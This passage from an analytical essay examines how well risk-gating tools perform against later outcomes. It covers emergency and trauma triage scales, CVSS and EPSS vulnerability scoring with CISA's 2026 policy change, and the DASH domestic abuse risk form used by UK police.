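By this measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The undertriage rate is a share of all visits, and most patients were never in danger, so it doesn't measure how often nurses undertriaged those who were. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of patients who had a critical intervention and had put the rest in levels whose patients can wait. Those patients included some with strokes at level 4 and some with septic shock at level 3.

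The specificity was 83.4%. Together with the number of patients at each level, these figures imply that about 3% of visits involved a critical intervention, and that about one in nine patients at level 1 or 2 had one. The low positive predictive value matters less here, because a flag mainly means that a doctor sees the patient sooner.

Some of the misses are less alarming than others. Of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour, 60.9% were undertriaged, but most of these were at level 2, only one level too low. The remaining 14.1% were at levels 3 to 5. About half of the level 3 patients who counted as undertriaged because of a drug on the second list had received concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar. A patient's blood sugar can fall while they wait, and Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions cannot fully allow for unexpected deterioration.

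The comparison also assumes that the nurse knew exactly what care the patient would need. It measures how far triage falls short of a perfect forecast, so the one-third figure doesn't show how many of the nurses' decisions were careless.

Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 96,071 adult visits to one hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. A nurse gave each patient an ESI level on arrival, and the treating physician gave another when the visit ended, following the same algorithm but knowing what had happened. The researchers grouped the levels into high, moderate and low urgency, and the two ratings fell into different groups in 16,426 visits, or 17%.

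Patients whom the physician later moved to a higher urgency level had more admissions and more critical outcomes than patients who stayed at the nurse's level, and patients whom the physician moved down had fewer. Physicians judged that 18.4% of the patients whom nurses had rated as low urgency belonged at a higher level. So even when trained raters use the same levels, a rating made before care often differs from one made afterwards. The true gap may be larger, because the nurse's rating had guided the care that the physician was reviewing.

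### A comparison of three triage systems

Dutch hospitals use several triage systems, which lets researchers compare them. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (Van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) covers 696,518 visits to seven emergency departments. Some departments used the ESI, some the Manchester Triage System, which uses flowcharts of symptoms, and some the Netherlands Triage Standard. The researchers converted all the ratings to a four-level scale, from "not urgent" to "most urgent".

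The percentages their abstract gives as mortality in the lowest level are shares of all in-hospital deaths: 0.8% for the ESI, 6.3% for Manchester and 12.4% for the Netherlands standard. For example, of the patients who died in hospital after triage with the Netherlands standard, 12.4% had been rated "not urgent". Dividing the deaths by the number of patients at that level gives far lower rates.

| "Not urgent" patients | ESI | Manchester | Netherlands |
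|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 27,718 | 93,456 | 63,039 |
| In-hospital deaths | 32 | 349 | 407 |
| Mortality according to the abstract | 0.8% | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| Deaths divided by patients | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.65% |
| Admissions according to the abstract | 3.9% | 23.1% | 34.3% |
| Admissions divided by patients | 6.8% | 18.9% | 26.3% |

The admission figures in the abstract have a similar fault. Each is the sum of the lowest level's percentage shares of ordinary ward admissions, of medium and cardiac care admissions, and of intensive care admissions. These percentages have different denominators, so their sum is meaningless.

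The ESI still has the safest bottom level after these corrections, though by a smaller margin. This is partly because nurses using it put only 12.9% of patients there, compared with 39.0% under the Netherlands standard. They put 68.7% of patients in the next level up, and that group had 1,500 of the 4,029 in-hospital deaths among ESI patients. Only one hospital used the ESI, so some of the difference may also come from that hospital's patients or staff.

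Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van Wegen et al.*, objected that a scale can be better than the alternatives without being good. The letter repeats the misleading mortality percentages, but its main point holds. Mirhaghi counted patients in the top two levels as flagged, then compared the share of the sickest patients each system flagged. By the published counts, the ESI flagged 62% of the patients who later died in hospital (Mirhaghi's table has 58%), Manchester 60% and the Netherlands standard 55%. The order reverses for patients admitted to intensive, cardiac or medium care, of whom the ESI flagged 60%, Manchester 66% and the Netherlands standard 72%. The Netherlands standard also flagged the most patients overall.

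Which system looks best therefore depends on the outcome chosen, and none of them identifies much more than 70% of the patients who have that outcome. Death in hospital is also a harsh test, because a patient may die ten days later from something no nurse could have detected on arrival. Of the patients who died in the emergency department itself, where the danger was presumably more visible, the ESI placed 89% in its top two levels, and the other two systems placed even more.

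### When the rating changes the outcome

All of these studies compare a triage rating with the patient's later outcome, but the rating also affects that outcome. This can make a triage system look better or worse than it is, and the same can happen with any gate that affects the outcomes used to evaluate it.

Effective treatment makes triage look less accurate when researchers use death as the outcome. Sasser and colleagues cite a national study in which severely injured adults were 25% less likely to die if they received care at a top-level trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital. Suppose that 1,000 severely injured people would each have a 20% chance of dying in an ordinary hospital, and that ambulance crews send 662 of them to a trauma centre, in line with the American sensitivity of 66.2%. If trauma centres were no better than other hospitals, about 132 of the flagged patients and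 68 of the missed ones would die, so the crews would have flagged 66% of the deaths, which matches their true sensitivity. With the 25% reduction, only about 99 of the flagged patients would die, and the share would fall to 59% even though the crews had made the same decisions.

With a 25% reduction in mortality, 99 of the flagged patients die, and the measured sensitivity falls to about 59%. If trauma centres could prevent three-quarters of the deaths, 33 flagged patients would die and the measured sensitivity would be 33%. The crews made the same decisions in all three cases. Better treatment makes their triage appear worse because it prevents deaths among the patients they flagged but not among those they missed.

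One good reason to use the Injury Severity Score (ISS) as the yardstick is that successful treatment doesn't turn a correct flag into a false alarm. A surgeon can repair a torn aorta, but the coder still records the tear. However, some patients die before doctors have found all their injuries, which makes their scores too low. Tillmann and colleagues therefore counted everyone who died within 24 hours as severely injured, whatever their score. That is reasonable with hospital records that may lack an autopsy, but it reintroduces the information about death that Baker and colleagues had removed.

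Hospital admission, as an outcome measure, creates the opposite error. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that the triage level itself influences how many tests physicians order and whether they admit a patient. Two people with the same stomach pain could be rated level 3 and level 4. The level 3 patient might go to the main department, where a doctor who has seen the rating orders blood tests and a scan and keeps the patient overnight. The level 4 patient might go to a fast-track area and be home in two hours. Both ratings would look correct in the data because only the level 3 patient was admitted.

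The ESI has this problem partly by design, because the nurse chooses among the lower levels by predicting how many resources the patient will use. Van Wegen and colleagues accept that low resource use at the bottom of the ESI is therefore expected. The same effect could also affect the Californian figures. A level 2 patient who uses fewer than two resources counts as overtriaged, but not if a doctor orders two tests because of the rating. The true rate of overtriage could therefore be higher than 28.9%.

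To find outcomes that depend less on the rating, some researchers count urgent treatment as the outcome, whether or not the patient survives. A patient who stops breathing and recovers on a ventilator was plainly in danger, and Sax and colleagues classified such patients as critically ill. Newgard and colleagues similarly checked the field triage rules against the need for critical resources within 24 hours. The rules' sensitivity was 80.1%, compared with 66.2% when checked against the ISS, although the confidence interval for the 80.1% figure ran from 65.8% to 89.4%.

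A doctor still has to decide to give the treatment. Few doctors would put someone on a ventilator because of a triage level, so this outcome depends much less on the triage level than hospital admission does. But the patients whom undertriage harms most, those who needed urgent treatment and never received it, will not appear in the data unless they died.

Another approach is to ask who would have benefited from the better care, since triage is meant to find those people. Dunham, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients*, note that the ISS lacks full endorsement as a measure of undertriage. Fuller and colleagues used an expert consensus on which injuries would benefit from fast treatment at a major trauma centre. At least a quarter of the patients who met that definition had an ISS of 14 or less, so the usual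 threshold would have classed them as minor. Only 31% had one of the urgent interventions on the researchers' list. The three measures identify overlapping but quite different groups of people.

It is less clear how much the choice of reference standard changes a tool's measured accuracy. Fuller and colleagues report that the American field triage rules had a sensitivity of 43% against the consensus definition and 70% against the ISS. For the Dutch rules, the figures were 27% and 26%. One of the American figures may be a mistake, because it is hard to see why changing the standard would affect the sensitivity of one set of rules so much and the other so little.

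### Finding the errors and reducing them

Triage has an advantage over most of the scales in the coming sections because hospitals record what happened to nearly everyone, so they can see which patients were undertriaged. In the Californian data, the risk of undertriage was 30% higher for patients taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs and 37% higher for patients with a recent stay in intensive care. Both facts are in the medical record before the patient arrives, and Sax and colleagues suggest showing them to the triage nurse. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, and the rate of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals.

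Changing the triage rules helps, at least for a while. Ontario's ambulance services adopted new field triage criteria in 2015, modelled on the American ones. Tillmann and colleagues estimate that undertriage immediately fell by 15.2%, after adjusting for changes in the patients, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. The written criteria had not changed, so a validation done only at launch would have overstated how well they worked by 2020.

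Statistical models may do better than checklists. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* (2026) tested the model behind a Dutch app for ambulance crews on 29,737 patients from the Utrecht region, of whom 3.1% had an ISS of 16 or more. The AUC was 0.850, and the predicted probabilities closely matched the observed rates, but this is easier to achieve when most patients have a very low risk. The model's Brier score (the average squared error of its predictions) was 0.025, compared with about 0.030 for assigning every patient a 3.1% risk.

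With the threshold set for a specificity of 65%, the model identified 85.2% of the severely injured patients. Existing triage in the region had missed 29.6% of them, so the app would halve the number of misses. But it would also raise overtriage, the share of people without severe injuries who are sent to trauma centres, from 13.4% to 35%. Among 10,000 injured people, crews using the app at that threshold would identify about 46 more of the severely injured and still miss about 46, while sending roughly 2,100 more people to trauma centres unnecessarily.

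## CVSS scores and the choice of which software flaws to fix

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) comes much closer to rating severity alone than a triage nurse does, because the nurse's rating also reflects how likely the patient is to get worse. CVSS therefore offers a fairly clean test of how well a gate works when it uses severity but not probability.

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. When someone discloses a software flaw, an analyst gives it a base score by answering eight multiple-choice questions. Four are about how easy an attack would be: whether the attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attack is complicated, whether it needs an account on the system, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Three are about how much a successful attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity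 and availability of the system. The last is whether the damage could spread beyond the flawed component.

Each answer stands for a fixed number. In version 3.1, if the damage can't spread, the two parts of the score are

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

C, I and A are 0.56 for a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, 0.22 for a limited loss and 0 for none. The other four numbers, one for each question about ease of attack, are higher when the attack is easier. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a server, with no account and no help from a victim, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, so its score is 9.8. If a victim had to click a link first, the score would be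 8.8.

The damage questions assume that the attack has succeeded, and the formula has no term for how many attackers are interested in exploiting the flaw. A flaw in an obscure program unknown to attackers can score 9.8, just like one in a popular web server.

### From a score to a deadline

FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 High and scores of 9.0 or above Critical, and many organisations used these labels to set deadlines for fixing flaws. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a directive that gave federal agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix High ones. The payment card industry's security standard also ties deadlines to CVSS.

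Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean fixing more than half of them. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) collected 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023, and 16,182 of them, or 57%, scored 7 or more.

### Comparing scores with real attacks

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) checked whether attackers use the flaws that score highly. They started with 49,599 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database and three smaller lists. The first had 8,122 flaws with published attack code. The second had 114 flaws that criminals were targeting with "exploit kits", ready-made attack software sold on the black market. The third had 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had detected in real viruses and attacks, and they used this list as the record of what attackers had exploited.

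Allodi and Massacci treated a CVSS score of 6 or more as a warning of exploitation. Across the whole database, this rule had a sensitivity of 78.7% and a specificity of 44.4%, so it missed about one in five exploited flaws and flagged more than half of the unexploited ones. By their counts, about 3.6% of the flagged flaws had been exploited, compared with 2.6% of all flaws.

A higher cut-off gives a better result on the same counts. At 9, the sensitivity is 48% and the specificity is 87%, for a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, compared with 1.4 at 6. The higher ratio is within the range that Pollanen gives for pretrial risk tools, so severity contains some information about which flaws attackers will use.

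The reason may be that attackers also consider severity. Most of the exploited flaws that were moderately hard to attack had a high impact, while those that were easy to attack ranged across every impact level. Attackers seem willing to do extra work only when the reward is large. The part of CVSS that rates ease of attack was much less informative, because nearly every flaw scored between 8 and 10.

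These raw comparisons could mislead if Symantec detects attacks on some kinds of software better than others, or if exploited flaws differ from the rest in other ways. Allodi and Massacci therefore ran a case-control study. The later journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), compares the method with the one researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. The exploited flaws were the cases. The researchers sampled flaws that resembled the cases from the database and the other two lists, and counted how many of them Symantec had seen in attacks. In the main analysis, they matched the flaws on their ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. They repeated the sampling 400 times and reported the median results.

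| Where the sample came from | Exploited, score 6 or more | Exploited, score below 6 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Flaws with published attack code | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Flaws in black-market kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 |

In the matched sample from the national database, the CVSS score had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 23.8%. The figures were 97.2% and 23.1% for flaws with published attack code, and 97.4% and 32.0% for flaws included in the kits.

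The researchers treat the last column as the reduction in risk from fixing the higher-scoring flaws. They conclude that patching by score alone achieves little, and contrast it with seat belts, which reduce deaths by 43%. This comparison is unfair to CVSS because the seat belt figure is a relative reduction, whereas 3.5 is a difference in percentage points. That difference is small mainly because attackers use so few flaws. The higher-scoring flaws in the first row were still more than three times as likely to have been exploited as the lower-scoring ones.

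The matching also makes CVSS look worse than it would in practice. The damage ratings make up half of the base score, so matching on them removes much of the variation that could help the score distinguish between flaws. This probably explains why specificity fell from 44.4% in the raw data to 23.8% after matching. Organisations choose among unmatched flaws, so the raw figures are closer to their situation.

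The result for black-market kits is stronger, though the 20% in its last row is only two flaws out of ten. Before any matching, Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the flaws in the kits, compared with 4% of the other flaws with published attack code and 2% of the rest. But a flaw is in a kit because a criminal has already built an attack on it, so its presence there is close to evidence of exploitation. Allodi and Massacci also compared scores with attacks already on record, which tests what Cronbach and Meehl call concurrent validity. A fair test of prediction needs scores from before the attacks.

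### The defence of CVSS

Defenders of CVSS usually say it wasn't designed to measure risk. FIRST tells users not to rely on the base score alone. It also provides optional adjustments for current threats and for the importance of the affected machine, but the National Vulnerability Database doesn't supply these by default because they depend on the date and the organisation. Allodi's doctoral thesis objects that people who use the score alone are assuming that attackers are equally likely to exploit every flaw.

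The defence is right about what the scale measures, but it doesn't help an organisation that already uses the scale to gate decisions. Official guidance also encouraged this use, as in a US government protocol, quoted by Allodi and Massacci, that recommended base scores as an aid to deciding which flaws to fix first. Severity and probability are only loosely related, so relying on severity scores in this way was more than a minor mistake.

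### Estimating the chance of an attack

FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily from evidence such as the flaw's age, the software's maker, online discussion, published attack code and the answers used to calculate the flaw's CVSS score. The first version, from 2021, predicted exploitation within 12 months of disclosure and had an AUC of 0.838, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026).

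CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) since 2021. It adds a flaw when there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack and a fix is available. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, an unofficial tracker, counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026.

A third approach replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst judges whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it would give them partial or total control, and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the system. These judgements lead to one of four instructions, from "Track" (fix it on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible).

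Shimizu and Hashimoto compared some of these approaches on their 28,377 flaws. They used two records of exploitation. One covers 28 flaws that attackers had tried to use against one organisation's web servers, and the other covers 90 that security companies had reported as exploited. They also tested a combined rule, which flags a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it either is in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

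| Rule | Flaws flagged | Found, web server attacks (of 28) | Found, company reports (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 16,182 | 28 | 81 |
| In KEV | about 105 | 15 | 78 |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | about 900 | 24 | 44 |
| Combined rule | about 850 | 24 | 77 |

The combined rule reduced the number of urgent fixes by about 95% and still flagged roughly 86% of the exploited flaws in each record. Shimizu and Hashimoto say that combining KEV and EPSS flagged 57 exploited flaws that neither would have flagged alone. That can't be right, because the combined rule flags a flaw only if KEV or EPSS flags it.

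For the flaws in the company reports, KEV alone did better than the combined rule and required an eighth of the work. But CISA and the security companies learn about many of the same attacks, and the researchers used the catalogue as it stood at the end of the study period, so KEV's result partly reflects attacks that were already recorded in it.

EPSS had a similar advantage. Shimizu and Hashimoto used each flaw's highest score during the 13 months, which may have come after the first attacks. A security team checking the scores every day might have acted on that peak, but perhaps too late. *ThreatLens* (2026) warns about this kind of test, in which a model uses information that nobody had when the decision was due.

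### A test with frozen scores

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) avoided this problem by reconstructing each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. Martinuz and Ceravolo took the flaws published between mid-March and the end of December 2025, excluded withdrawn entries and flaws already in KEV, and used CVSS and EPSS separately to select 5% of the remaining 38,368. They then checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the following 180 days and found only 40, a base rate of about 0.1%.

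The EPSS list contained 16 of the 40 and the CVSS list contained 5. A random 5% would have contained two on average. Both lists did better than chance, EPSS by much more, but 21 of the 40 were on neither. The positive predictive value was low, at about one in 120 for EPSS and one in 380 for CVSS.

Most of the CVSS list depended on a tie-breaking rule. The cut-off fell at a score of 9.8, which 3,743 flaws shared, but the list had room for only 1,678 of them. The researchers chose the ones published earliest. Choosing differently among the tied flaws could have caught as few as three of the 40 or as many as nine, still fewer than EPSS caught.

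The advantage of EPSS did not clearly continue into 2026. Of the 15,141 flaws published from January to March, CISA later added 11 to KEV. Selection by CVSS had included four of them and selection by EPSS three, but breaking ties differently could have put the CVSS count anywhere from one to five. Eleven cases are too few to show whether EPSS had become less accurate. This test doesn't cover the new version of EPSS that FIRST released in June 2026.

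The choice of scorer can change a decision, as it did for CVE-2025-68613, a flaw from the 2025 group. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and was on both lists. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had scored it 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list, while its EPSS score had risen from 0.035 to 0.638. CISA added it to KEV in March 2026. Scorers often disagree, and Allodi (2020) found that the disagreement could be large.

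Waiting 30 days makes the test clean but excludes most of the flaws that CISA added to KEV. Of the 132 flaws from the 2025 group that CISA listed within about seven months of publication, 92 were already in KEV by day 30. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from day 7 instead, EPSS identified 23 of the 60 flaws listed later and CVSS identified 14, although different tie-breaking could have raised the CVSS figure to 21. The case for EPSS over CVSS is therefore weaker in the first week, when many of the urgent decisions have to be made.

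### Why the systems disagree

An organisation that consults several scoring systems will often get conflicting advice. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. After sorting the scores into bands, the researchers found a Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

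The kappa figures exaggerate the disagreement between CVSS and EPSS. The researchers divided each scale into ten equal bands, so a CVSS score of 9.5 counted as agreeing only with an EPSS probability above 90%. Hardly any flaw has a probability that high, so kappa would be low even if the two systems ranked the flaws identically. The rank correlations, which are a fairer comparison, were weak to moderate, as one would expect from systems that measure different things.

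Koscinski and colleagues also looked back at all 1,226 flaws then in KEV. Fewer than 20% had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22% had no score. The missing scores are a real weakness, because a gate based on EPSS needs a score to work. But the researchers were too harsh in treating scores below 0.5 as failed predictions. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each and attackers use 100 of them, its predictions are perfectly calibrated, even though none of the 100 scored above 0.5. Only about one flaw in a thousand ends up in KEV, so 10% is a very strong warning.

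The same paper reports that CVSS gave a score of 7 or more to 12 of the 13 Microsoft flaws known to be exploited, but also to more than half of all 600 flaws. Exploited flaws alone can be used to measure a gate's sensitivity, but not how often it raises false alarms.

### What the exploitation records leave out

All of these results depend on what counts as exploitation, and no one detects every attack. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that a catalogue from the security company VulnCheck lists 4,599 exploited flaws, more than twice as many as CISA's. Some of the "false alarms" in these studies are probably flaws that attackers used without anyone noticing.

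The choice of record can greatly change the results. KEV contained 87% of the exploited flaws in Shimizu and Hashimoto's company reports. They compare this with earlier research by the developers of EPSS, which found that KEV covered only 5.9% of the exploited flaws in a much larger set of attack data. EPSS has the same problem, though less visibly, because its model learns from attacks that somebody detected.

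KEV is also retrospective by design. It doesn't assign severity scores, but like an incident log, it includes a flaw only after an attack. A listing is a good reason to fix a flaw quickly, because attackers who have a working method tend to reuse it, but it comes too late to protect the first victims.

Fixing flaws may prevent some of the attacks that would have shown a warning was correct, much as good treatment can prevent the harm that would have shown a triage decision was correct. The effect is probably smaller for software flaws, because attackers can still use a flaw against other companies after one company fixes it, and the flaw will still appear in the records.

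A more basic gap is that these studies measure whether attackers used a flaw, not how much damage they did. CVSS predicts attacks poorly, but it might still predict the losses from a successful attack well, which is closer to what FIRST designed it to rate. None of these studies tested whether it does. Koscinski and colleagues call for better data on how attacks affect the organisations targeted. Without such data, CVSS's severity ratings remain largely unchecked.

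Severity still matters when the probability is low. Suppose a flaw in a hospital's drug pumps has a 0.5% chance of causing a $20 million disaster, while a flaw in its public website has a 30% chance of causing $50,000 of damage. If the hospital gated fixes on probability alone, it would fix the website first, even though the expected harm is $100,000 for the pumps and only $15,000 for the website. Allodi and Massacci make a similar exception for nuclear power plants, where even a software crash could become a national emergency. EPSS can't make this distinction because it estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw somewhere in the world, regardless of what a particular organisation runs.

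### The 2026 change in US policy

In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced its 2019 directive and its 2021 directive, which had set deadlines for flaws in KEV. Federal agencies no longer have to use CVSS to decide what to fix first. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) lists what they must consider: whether the system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers could automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. Agencies must fix flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade.

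Three of these factors come almost directly from CISA's decision tree. Severity is still among them, but it has two levels instead of the hundred in a CVSS score. That is probably a sensible trade, since thousands of flaws tie at 9.8 despite the extra precision of CVSS.

Security practitioners generally welcomed the change but doubted whether agencies would carry it out well. One practitioner, Denis Calderone, asked who would make sure that agencies assessed their risks properly rather than just ticking boxes, given the cuts to CISA's budget and staff. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for cloud providers. It is too early to know whether the new rules will prevent more attacks than the old ones did.

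## Domestic abuse risk forms used by police

Police officers in England and Wales have to estimate how likely serious harm is whenever they attend a domestic abuse call. Since 2009 most forces have used the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence) form. The officer asks the victim its 27 questions, then grades the risk as standard, medium or high.

Police, victims' advocates and academics developed the form together. They based the questions on research into repeat violence and included several about factors that earlier studies had linked to murder and serious assault (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*). The officer asks, for example, whether the victim is very frightened, whether the abuse is getting worse, whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle them and whether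 the abuser has a criminal record.

A high grade means the officer sees signs of a risk of serious harm, which could happen at any time. Medium means serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change, and standard means there are no signs of serious harm. Guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more "yes" answers, but officers can overrule the count. A high grade normally sends the case to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC), where police and other services plan how to protect the victim and manage the abuser. Victims graded medium get much less help, so the grade controls access to support.

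Forces have used the grades very differently. Grogger and colleagues cite a 2014 inspection of 28 forces, in which ten graded fewer than 10% of cases high and three graded more than 80% high. A "high" grade must have meant very different probabilities of harm in those forces.

### Officers' grades and later violence

In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) tested the grades on the records of a large, unnamed city force. They started with about 350,000 incidents and kept one for each pair of victim and abuser, the first after at least two years without a recorded incident. That left 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners, and 19,510 between other relatives.

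The outcome was a violent or sexual crime at least as serious as an assault with injury, committed against the same victim within a year. The researchers set that threshold using the Crime Severity Score, which the Office for National Statistics bases largely on the sentences each type of offence receives. They thus used a retrospective severity scale to judge a forecast, as trauma researchers do with the Injury Severity Score.

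Serious harm followed 5.6% of the partner incidents. Officers had graded 5.7% of those cases high, compared with 3.5% of the cases where no serious harm followed. In 1,000 incidents, about 56 victims later suffered serious harm, and officers had graded three of those cases high. The AUC for the three grades was 0.544, barely better than guessing.

The individual questions predicted serious harm little better. Officers' grades depended most on how frightened the victim was and whether the abuse was getting worse, but neither answer was a useful predictor. The best predictors were the abuser's criminal record and problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health, though even these were weak. When Turner and colleagues trained a statistical model on all 27 answers, its AUC was only 0.596.

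Some "yes" answers predicted a lower risk of serious harm. When their other answers were the same, victims who reported conflict over contact with children were less likely to suffer serious harm, perhaps because other people were already involved in those families. An officer who simply counts the "yes" answers would treat that conflict as added risk.

Many answers were also wrong. In 52% of cases where the form listed no criminal history for the abuser, the force's own records showed one. In 19% of the incidents that otherwise qualified for the study, the officer had entered "not known" for every question. These gaps are not surprising, since a victim may be frightened, injured or unwilling to talk to the police, but reweighting the answers cannot fully make up for them.

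### Predictions from police records

Police already hold information that doesn't depend on the interview. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, built a model from criminal records, earlier domestic abuse reports, incident details, local statistics and DASH answers. Its AUC was 0.748 for partner violence and 0.763 for other domestic abuse. Removing everything that came from DASH lowered the AUC for partner violence by 0.0001. The strongest predictor was how recently the abuser had been involved in another domestic abuse incident.

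The researchers report that the model identified 19.1% of the partners who later suffered serious harm, compared with 3.7% for officers who graded the same number of cases high. This fivefold advantage is probably overstated. The officers' reported error rates imply that they graded about 2% of cases high, but the paper puts the share at 4.2%. Correcting for this would reduce the advantage to roughly two and a half times. The likelihood ratio was about 5.3 for the model and 2 for the officers, which puts the model close to American ambulance crews using the field triage rules.

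Grogger and colleagues reached a similar result with 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police. Their outcome was any violence with injury or sexual offence that police recorded between the same two people within a year, which followed 11.8% of calls. In the data held out for testing, officers graded 1,380 calls as high risk, and 215 of these were followed by such an offence. A model using two years of criminal and domestic abuse records flagged 1,331 calls, and 450 of these were followed by one. The model's AUC was 0.68, and adding the DASH answers raised it only to 0.70.

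Grogger and colleagues suspect that the officers' task is too hard. An officer has to weigh 27 answers, some of which indicate lower risk once the others are known, and may never learn whether earlier grades were right. The busiest officer in the data had handled 282 calls, while the model was trained on nearly 149,000 calls with known outcomes.

### A more favourable study

Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They identified three groups of offenders from 24,889 crimes and incidents recorded by Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales from 2016 to 2019. Offenders in the "deadly" group had committed murder, manslaughter, attempted murder, arson endangering life or an assault intended to cause serious harm. Those in the "persistent" group each had at least five domestic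 abuse incidents, and those in the control group each had only one, which was not deadly.

Of the 141 deadly offenders, 62 had a usable DASH form from an earlier incident. Officers had graded 16 of those 62 cases (25.8%) as high risk, about five times the rate among controls (23 of 432, or 5.3%). The AUC was 0.67 for distinguishing deadly offenders from controls and 0.62 for distinguishing persistent offenders. Caulfield and colleagues note that similar forms in other countries average about 0.65.

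Answers to 15 of the 27 questions did not differ significantly between the deadly and control groups, although with only 62 deadly cases the study could easily have missed a modest difference. A shorter form with the five best questions had an AUC of 0.80. The researchers chose and tested those questions on the same cases, so the result may not hold elsewhere, as they warn.

The strangulation question did distinguish the groups, with "yes" answers in 30% of deadly cases and 12% of controls. But "yes" answers are also common when nobody dies. In the 2019 study, victims answered "yes" in about 10% of partner incidents, or more than 4,000 times.

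### Why the verdicts differ

The AUCs aren't directly comparable, because Grogger and colleagues merged the standard and medium grades before calculating theirs. The last row of the table gives AUCs for all three studies with those grades merged, calculated from each study's published proportions.

| | Turner and colleagues (2019), partners | Grogger and colleagues | Caulfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
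| Harm to be predicted | Assault with injury or worse | Violence with injury or a sexual offence | Killing or potentially deadly violence |
| Comparison group | All other cases | All other cases | Offenders with one incident |
| Graded high before the harm | 5.7% | 11.2% | 25.8% |
| Graded high in the comparison group | 3.5% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| AUC for high against the rest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

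The first two studies agree closely, and the third still looks better, perhaps partly because of the outcome it measured. Officers may be better at recognising people capable of killing than people who will commit another assault, and deadly violence is also more likely to reach police records.

The comparison group probably matters more. Caulfield and colleagues used a case-control design and excluded everyone with a second incident from the control group. This left out many of the cases officers would find hardest to tell apart from the deadly ones. Officers had graded 16.2% of the persistent offenders as high risk, and high grades were only 1.6 times as common before deadly violence as in that group, the same ratio as in the 2019 study. The comparison is rough because the persistent offenders' forms came from early in a series of incidents, but it suggests that much of the fivefold difference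 reflects the difference between repeat and one-time offenders.

Dyfed-Powys Police may also have used the form better. The force had trained its officers in domestic abuse, and a special desk looked up the abuser's history while the officer was at the scene. A supervisor then reviewed each grade. Since police records predict violence better than the victim's answers do, giving officers those records could well have made their grades more accurate. Caulfield and colleagues call this explanation speculative because they didn't compare the force with any other.

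### What a fivefold difference means when deadly violence is rare

The 141 deadly offenders and 24,889 incidents in the Dyfed-Powys data give a base rate of about 0.57%. The table applies this rate, and the proportions officers graded high, to 10,000 cases.

| | Deadly violence follows | No deadly violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 529 | 544 |
| Standard or medium | 42 | 9,414 | 9,456 |
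| Total | 57 | 9,943 | 10,000 |

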